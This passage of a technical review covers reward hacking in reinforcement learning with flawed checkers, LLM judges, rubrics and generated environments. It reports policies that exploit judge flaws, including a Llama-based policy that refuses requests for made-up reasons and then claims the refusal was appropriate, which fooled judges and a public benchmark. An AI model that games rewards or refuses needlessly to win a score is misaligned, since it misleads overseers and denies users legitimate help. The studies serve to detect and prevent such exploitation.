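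| Flaw in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B, true accuracy | OLMo3-7B, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
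| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last flaw left both models far worse than they had been before training. Each of the last two rules accepts any response that contains a particular word, yet one stalled progress and the other wiped out the skill. Egashira and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the difference arose because the models had learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary answer. They followed the polite word with normal, mostly correct arithmetic, but with the programming word they wrote code they had no means of running and then invented a result.

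They turned this into a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses that contain the trigger, calculated with the exact checker. A positive value means that these responses are correct more often than other responses to the same problem. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare phrases with a negative one tended to die out. Phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses and the second in 5.9%. True reward ended at 0.02 with the first and 0.89 with the second.

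Advantages come from comparing rewards within a group, so training plateaus when nearly every response earns the same reward. With the rule that accepted near misses, FPR rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned a reward, so the advantages were close to zero and training did little to make the policy more exact. At that point the training reward is near its maximum, and J, measured on the policy's current responses, is near zero.

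The starting error rates would not have predicted these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This lowered the starting false positive rate but worsened the final result. The one-sided rule probably pushed the policy toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

False negatives were less dangerous because the policy could learn to give correct responses that the checker accepted. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both improved at arithmetic. This is possible only if the checker accepts some correct responses. If it rejects every response on a subject, the policy can learn nothing about that subject.

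Two further results suggest what limits exploitation. The rule that had ruined the other two models did not affect an instruction-tuned model that never produced the programming word during training. When the rule worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, probably because honest attempts soon earned a reward more often than that.

Occasional correct grades also help. Using the exact checker at every tenth step mostly turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The policy usually kept using the trigger alongside correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps graded by the exact checker.

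The same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. These results all come from one arithmetic task and flaws that the researchers chose, and real judges fail in messier ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which over 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to a single empty opening phrase that its judge accepted. In another experiment, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. Chance evidently affects whether a policy finds a flaw, so one clean run does not show that a judge is safe.

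### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have a dozen known flaws, and a developer would like to know which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define the exposure of a pattern as

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × FPR of the judge on that pattern

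Their runs used 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time receives 2.3. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern sooner, although an audit of the judge alone would flag the second as the bigger threat.

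The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers examined 14 patterns of worthless answer, including bare symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and text that imitates instructions to the grader. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical example of each pattern. Before the main training, they fine-tuned three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with examples of all 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A pattern could therefore be common in one version and rare in another while the judge's false positive rate on it stayed the same.

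Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, they paired each of four judges with both hard and easy problems and with all three versions of the policy. Another 9 runs used three more judges on hard problems, and 3 control runs used a policy without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that contained the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 points in two successive tests.

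The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure (FPR times frequency) in all 12, the highest FPR in only 6, and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency. The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict exploitation. Among the first four judges, the more accurate ones were, if anything, exploited more. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, discussed in the previous section, was more accurate than the model it came from but easier to fool. Here the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one, as their exposures predicted.

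Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Patterns received between 234 and 804 rewards before they counted as exploited, and exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. For the two patterns in the illustration, it would begin around steps 90 and 120, with a wide margin of error.

Lyu and colleagues used these same runs to fit the timing, so they also recorded predictions before ten new runs. Six of these used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In four of the six, the more exposed pattern was more frequent but had the lower FPR. In the other two, it was less frequent but fooled the judge three times as often. In all six, the policy exploited the more exposed pattern first, within the predicted range of steps but always earlier than the central estimate. In the other four runs,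 a simple rule blocked one known pattern. Ranking patterns by exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of these runs, while ranking by FPR alone predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that had previously been exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy found another one.

Exposure does not predict a run's final outcome. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later overtook the first. GRPO reinforces patterns that the judge accepts more often than the group's average. Once most responses follow a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the average is about 60%, so a pattern it accepts 90% of the time can spread if the policy still produces it.

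### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 cases occurred on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times, even though the judges accepted the worthless answers equally often in both groups.

On hard problems, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so an accepted trick was often one of very few successes in its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, these judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses, and an accepted trick had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

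Easy problems also give the trick more honest competition. Lyu and colleagues express the average advantage of a pattern as

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. Take the illustration's first pattern, with an FPR of 60%. When q is 21%, as on hard problems, its average advantage is +0.96. When q is 64%, as on easy ones, it is −0.08, so training slowly removes the pattern. The second pattern, with its FPR of 90%, keeps an advantage of +0.54 even on easy problems. Multiplying this formula by the pattern's frequency separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mostly because it correctly ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

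Developers who generate tasks by machine often want problems at the edge of the policy's ability, because the policy learns little from easy ones. But a judge's mistakes affect training most on those problems. A faulty task that no honest attempt can pass is even worse, because every reward given for it is an error.

The evidence for exposure comes from a single small policy, and the researchers had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy fell into any of the 14 classes, which puts exposure below 0.03 rewards per step. In the main runs, no pattern with exposure below 1.92 was exploited, and the control runs showed no exploitation. The 12 successful predictions involve just three starting versions of the policy. Larger models may develop exploits that nobody has listed, and a pattern too rare to appear in an audit could still emerge in a longer run. The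 threshold of about two rewards per step probably depends on the batch size, because each update averages over the whole batch.

Planted patterns have a realistic counterpart, since models often learn from the recorded work of other models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of such records contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A developer who filters only by the training reward will keep the records that contain hacking.

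### Judges that reason before they score

Concern about over-optimised rewards predates LLM judges. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues showed that rewarding an agent wrongly in a few states can lead it to nearly the worst possible result, as Gupta and Joshi recount. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in language models. They used one reward model in place of the true preferences and trained others to imitate it. When they optimised a policy against an imitation, the policy's score from that imitation kept rising, but its score from the original eventually fell.

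*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is harder to exploit. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to a broad mix of requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the reference judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new requests.

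After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree on a fixed set of responses. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the pattern from 2023, with the training reward rising while the reference score fell. Neither larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, nor rubrics written by the reference model prevented this. Policies trained with reasoning judges achieved high reference scores, and more reasoning by the judge led to higher scores.

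Some of that success was false. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse requests for made-up reasons and then assert that its refusal was appropriate. This fooled the reference judge, even though its instructions included a rule meant to stop responses from gaming the score. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On that benchmark's creative-writing tasks, the policy's responses beat the baseline model's in about 90% of comparisons, which placed this small model above several leading models of the time.

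The reasoning judges may have passed on the reference judge's blind spots along with its standards. They worked well only when they had learned from its reasoning, and a policy trained against a close imitation of the reference judge will tend to find flaws that both judges share. GPT-4.1 is not an independent check either, since it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. The training reward, the reference score on new requests and the public benchmark all showed a large improvement, and Liu and colleagues discovered what the policy was doing when they read its responses.

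## Can a score rise because the rubric is incomplete?

A policy can earn more reward from a rubric without writing better responses. The judge may misapply a criterion and give credit for something the response does not contain, or it may apply every criterion correctly when the rubric leaves out something that matters. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an omission. If a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris, a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

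A better judge would not change that score, because the judge made no mistake. An audit would not reveal the problem either if the human graders used the same rubric, because they would agree with the judge every time and J would be 1.

### Separating the two faults

In May 2026 researchers at the company Scale AI published an experiment that measures both. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own machine-written rubric. The reward is

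R = [ Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

where w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things a response should do, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe faults. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely illness, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for recommending antibiotics. A response that names the illness, lists no warning signs and does not recommend antibiotics earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. In the rubrics of this experiment every weight was positive, so a fault cost the policy something only if a criterion required its absence.

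Within each subject, the training runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but never supplied the training reward. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward therefore comes from the judge. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

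With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply. In medicine, the panel's reward also rose at first, from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy first learned to meet more of the criteria, but the training reward then kept rising without further improvement in the policy.

### The exploitation rate

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credit. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

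| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous checkpoint | Judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | 5 | no | yes | 0 |
| Names two warning signs | 4 | no | yes | 3 |
| Explains why the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor | 2 | yes | yes | 3 |

The last criterion is not new, so the newly credited weight is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The first criterion is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the rate is 5/12, or 42%. Requiring unanimity keeps the rate low. If a majority were enough, the third criterion would also count and the rate would be 8/12, or 67%.

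With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't producing more false credit. Once the policy has learned the legitimate ways to meet the criteria, it earns less new correct credit, so the same amount of false credit makes up a larger share. But legitimate gains should also run out under the strong judge, where the rate stayed flat.

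Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

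### How judges misapply a criterion

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only some parts of a criterion, although its instructions required all of them. In 35%, it treated something the response had only implied as if it were stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a passage on the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

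*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. A patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

They also tested how much such credit depends on what the response contains. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 credited responses, removing everything that met the credited criterion and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content, but even if it sometimes failed, these judges were plainly not checking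 most criteria closely.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Regrading with three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy receives a question with the rubric in its instructions and writes ten responses. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

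gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.25, so each token is typically e^−0.25 = 0.78 times as likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write what the rubrics reward, the gap moves toward zero. The gap could also shrink because the responses written with the rubric got worse, but with the weak judge, the panel's reward for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

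In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward across checkpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both quantities rise for much of training, and any two rising curves correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, while the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit was small in the medical runs with the weak judge, where stopping at the peak of the training reward would have lowered the panel's reward by at most 1.81%.

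The gap also cannot show that the rubric omits something, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, whatever the rubric contains. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the run made the responses worse according to the panel's overall ratings.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

To test for omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy with the untrained model on 500 medical questions, once with the rubric and once without it. In the comparison without the rubric, each panel model saw every pair of responses in both orders and rated both responses from 1 to 7, first on five qualities and then overall.

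The same panel of frontier models compared the same responses from the trained policy and the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. This policy had trained with the strong judge. On 432 questions, neither comparison ended in a tie. Of these, the majority of the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 (86%) when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%) when it didn't.

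| Rating without the rubric, 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Across the four runs, replacing the weak judge with the stronger one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to about 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A public benchmark that also used rubrics would not have revealed the remaining loss. On HealthBench, this policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

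Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require a response to be free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. The policy probably made more mistakes mostly because it made more claims.

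### How far to trust the reversal

This explanation rests on correlations. Nobody trained a second policy with the same setup but with rubrics that put more weight on errors, and each run used a single random seed.

The judges without a rubric had biases too. Their instructions emphasised factual correctness and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Conciseness was also one of the five ratings. A judge with those instructions will penalise the kind of response that training produced. Doctors might agree with that standard, but no doctor compared the two models' responses. However, LLM judges are known to favour long answers when they have no such instructions, and the judges here did find the trained policy's responses more complete.

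The panel consists of models too, and earlier sections showed how often frontier models make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 6,400 criteria, using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the panel's unanimous verdicts did no better. When the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave, the panel may therefore be wrong, and the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% could include many such cases. The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one, but its exploitation rates were much higher and they rose. A constant error rate in the panel would not explain this.

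Other experiments found a similar divergence with different graders. In *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade responses to the harder HealthBench questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Fan and Yoon saw the training reward rise while a newer panel's score fell. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced exploitation with judges they had deliberately biased. These results support the finding about misapplied criteria, but there is much less evidence for the reversal between grading with and without a rubric.

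### Repairing the rubric

The reversal in the Scale AI experiment happened even though the rubrics came from a collection written from trusted reference answers, a method proposed to make criteria specific and correct. A good answer shows a rubric writer what to include, but it gives few clues about the mistakes other answers might contain.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric before training. One model writes a bad response that satisfies the whole rubric, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. They then used the rubrics to pick the better of two responses on nine test sets. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked correctly 70.1% of the time. The best method that refines rubrics using existing responses reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. Training with the repaired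 rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Other researchers add criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare responses from the current policy with those from an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria, each with a positive weight. They prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so each correct addition lowers this upper bound. They report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

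*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several repairs in one experiment. At each step, its own method compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script" and the policy returned Python code. The method added a criterion that rules out programming scripts. A response that breaks a rule of this kind receives zero reward overall, because under ordinary averaging the policy could make up the loss on other criteria.

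| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 78.1 |
| Fixed rubrics | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Fixed rubrics plus two general criteria against gaming | 6.0 | 84.6 |
| Criteria added by the method of Rezaei and colleagues | 6.8 | 80.4 |
| CARE | 10.8 | 86.7 |

InfoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. A policy in the previous section won on Arena-Hard by fooling the judge, so the Arena-Hard scores here deserve some suspicion. Fixed rubrics improved the scores on both benchmarks, which suggests that an incomplete rubric does not always leave a policy worse than it started. In a longer comparison that started from the base version of the same model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers began to fall after step 100 with fixed rubrics alone, and after about step 220 when general criteria against gaming were added.

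CARE depends heavily on its reference answers. People agreed with 99.1% of its decisions about exploitation when the judge had the reference answer and with 67.1% when it did not. GPT-4.1 was far more capable than the policy in this experiment, but no model is far more capable than a frontier model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues instead leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. On science questions, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% when the reward ignored half the criteria, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points for the full rubric. Ignoring criteria at random makes the existing ones harder to exploit, but it cannot add missing ones. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses that gap more directly by rewarding the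 share of a response's content that is both correct and needed to answer the question. Padding and false claims then lower the score even if no criterion mentions them, although a judge still has to decide which claims are true.

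## Do machine-made environments work as they should?

An agent can fail a task because the environment is broken, and neither a better judge nor a more complete rubric will fix that. If the button that submits an order does nothing, no agent can complete a purchase, however capable it is. A broken environment can also reward the wrong behaviour, for example by letting an agent cancel an order that has already shipped.

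### How Agent World Model builds an environment

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, the six-step pipeline mentioned earlier that builds environments out of code. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, for about $57 per 100 environments.

1. **Scenario.** Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 describes 1,000 services, such as a shop or a clinic's booking system. The pipeline drops services that people mostly read, such as news sites, because their users rarely change any records.
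2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten tasks per service, with details such as product numbers, so that the agent does not need to ask for clarification.
3. **Database.** GPT-5 works out which tables the tasks require and fills them with suitable records. A task about updating a product's stock, for instance, needs a product that is in stock. An average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. **Tools.** GPT-5 first specifies the tools and then writes their code, about 2,000 lines for 35 tools.
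5. **Verification code.** For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt and lists the relevant changes.
6. **Verdict.** GPT-5 reads the attempt and the function's output, then chooses between "completed" (reward 1), "partially completed" (0.1), "agent error" (0) and "environment error" (0).

Wang and colleagues leave the final decision to a model because they consider code too rigid. In one case, the database looked the same before and after an attempt, so code alone would have recorded a failure, but the record of the attempt showed that the agent had succeeded. In another case, an agent created a duplicate event after a tool error and added a session to the duplicate. The tool calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the record of the attempt could have accepted it, but the code showed that the intended event had not changed.

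### What the pipeline's own checks catch

The pipeline runs each component after generating it. If the code crashes, a model summarises the error and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. The database, sample data and tool code each ran on the first attempt in 87% to 88% of cases. The pipeline allows failures in up to 10% of a database's tables and 10% of the commands that add records, but no errors when the environment starts up. If errors still exceed a limit after five attempts, the pipeline keeps the best attempt and continues.

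This loop finds code that crashes, but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5 as the generator, 99% to 100% of components ran. Yet a model reviewing the environments found bugs in 89% of them, compared with 83% of GPT-5's.

These bug counts are based on models' judgments. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected the same 100 GPT-5 environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and Claude in 83%, and they judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked, respectively. They disagreed much more about whether the tools were complete, which GPT-5.1 rated 3.65 out of 5 on average and Claude rated 4.98. Many of the bugs may be harmless. A manual inspection attributed 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into environment errors.

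Wang and colleagues also had models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave differing verdicts on 9.2% of the attempts, and Claude on 18.0%. These rates measure consistency, not accuracy, since a judge that accepted every attempt would be perfectly consistent.

A training log also can't show whether an unsolved task is hard or impossible. Qwen3-8B never solved 23.7% of its training tasks, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence that the tasks are challenging. But if 11.5% to 14% of tasks are blocked, impossible tasks could make up about half of the unsolved ones.

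### Checks that need no model's opinion

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated shopping site where the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the site had no working route to the cart. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart, and the success check required an order status that no button could set.

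A developer can detect such faults by running the environment, without asking a model whether it looks right.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No button sets the required order status | Run a reference solution, or search for any sequence of actions that passes the success check |
| Inconsistent state | Two prices for one mouse | Compare each displayed value with its database field; replay the same actions from the same start and compare the results |
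| Failing tool | "Add to cart" leaves the cart empty | Call the tool and compare the database before and after with the changes it should make |
| Success check that contradicts the instruction | The customer wants an exchange, but the check accepts a refund | Run the check on a correct final state, on an untouched database and on deliberately wrong final states |

The last check catches only mistakes that somebody anticipated. The altered sequences that tested Gaia2's verifier have the same limit, as do test suites for code. A model can write the reference solution for any of these checks, because the result of running it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the solution fails, something is wrong, though the fault may be in the solution itself.

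Agent World Model's own validation is less thorough. It confirms that an environment starts and can list its tools, but not that an agent can complete each task.

### Repairing 500 synthetic websites

Zhang and colleagues measured how many machine-made tasks an agent could complete at all. They generated 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. For each task, a program tried the sequences of actions available from the starting page, up to a maximum length. The task counted as feasible if some sequence passed the success check. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible by this test. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task.

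The system used fixed rules to check for broken links, invalid data and references to missing database fields, and GPT-4 to check for less obvious faults such as contradictory prices. It then repaired the affected parts and checked them again. After three rounds, 90.7% of tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%.

Fixed rules alone reached only 53.2%. On 1,286 defects that the researchers had labelled by hand, 96% of the defects the rules reported were real, but the rules found only 39% of all defects. Models are therefore useful for finding defects, even if a developer then tests each repair by running the task.

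The repair loop had used the same feasibility test that produced the headline figure, so Zhang and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. A separately written search program found solutions for 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks. When the researchers replayed 240 tasks themselves, 91.7% worked.

Feasibility is still a limited guarantee, because the search tests only whether the success check can be passed, not whether passing it fulfills the instruction. A task that asks for an exchange would count as feasible if its check accepted a refund. The search can also miss solutions longer than its limit.

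### What repair did to training

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in this experiment with PPO and tested it on synthetic sites it had not seen. The policy, which chose which page element to use, was a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a language model. It succeeded on 58.7% of tasks with the full system. Removing the feasibility checks from the repair process lowered the share of feasible tasks to 75.6% and the policy's success rate to 38.5%.

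The policy's success depended not only on feasible tasks but also on the simulator rejecting database changes that broke the site's rules. Without this safeguard, 93.9% of tasks remained feasible, but the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the policy's success fell to 48.1%. Zhang and colleagues also put individual defects back into repaired sites. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms harmed the policy most, while implausible content was more common but usually did less damage.

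They also tested the policy on three established benchmarks for using websites, without further training.

| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, with rewards for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Much of the total improvement came from the progress rewards rather than the repairs. On WebArena, the difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. The effect on a language model could also differ, because it already knows how a shop normally works.

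### Agent World Model on outside benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on 526 of their environments and tested them on three benchmarks: BFCLv3, which measures whether a model calls functions correctly; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the environment. They also included models trained with EnvScaler, another collection of 191 environments run by code. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

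| Training of Qwen3-8B | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Environments simulated by GPT-5 | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| Agent World Model, judge reads only the attempt | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| Agent World Model, code decides alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model, full method | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

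The full method beat the untrained model on all three benchmarks at all three sizes, which is good evidence that what the models learned was useful outside the training environments. Some of the gains were small or uneven. The MCP-Universe percentages are out of 179 tasks, so the 8B model went from solving 12 tasks to 20, and the 4B model only from 11 to 12. On BFCLv3, the 8B model gained 26.7 points on questions that needed the fewest function calls but only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. The overall BFCLv3 score also leaves out the hallucination category, in which the 8B model's score fell from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues suspect this drop came from a part of their reward that penalised the model for declining to use a tool.

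EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, even though the two model reviewers had judged about half of EnvScaler's tasks to be blocked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler's environments may overlap with τ²-bench. The reviewers' quality judgments did not predict which collection would do better on this benchmark.

### Running code or asking a model

New environments are easy to create when a model simulates the tools, but running them takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that simulating every step took about 18 model calls and 22,400 tokens per attempt. Their own system used 3,900 tokens because code handled navigation and typing, and a model only proposed changes to the database.

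Models trained in Agent World Model's code-run environments scored higher than models trained in environments simulated by GPT-5 in all nine comparisons, across three model sizes and three benchmarks. Training in the simulated environments raised the model's score in four comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. But when the judge for the code-run environments read only the model's attempt and not the database, those environments lost their advantage, with four wins, four losses and a tie against the simulated ones. The main benefit of running code may therefore be that the reward can depend on what happened in the database, though this is tentative because many of the differences are small.

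### Testing a simulator against real execution

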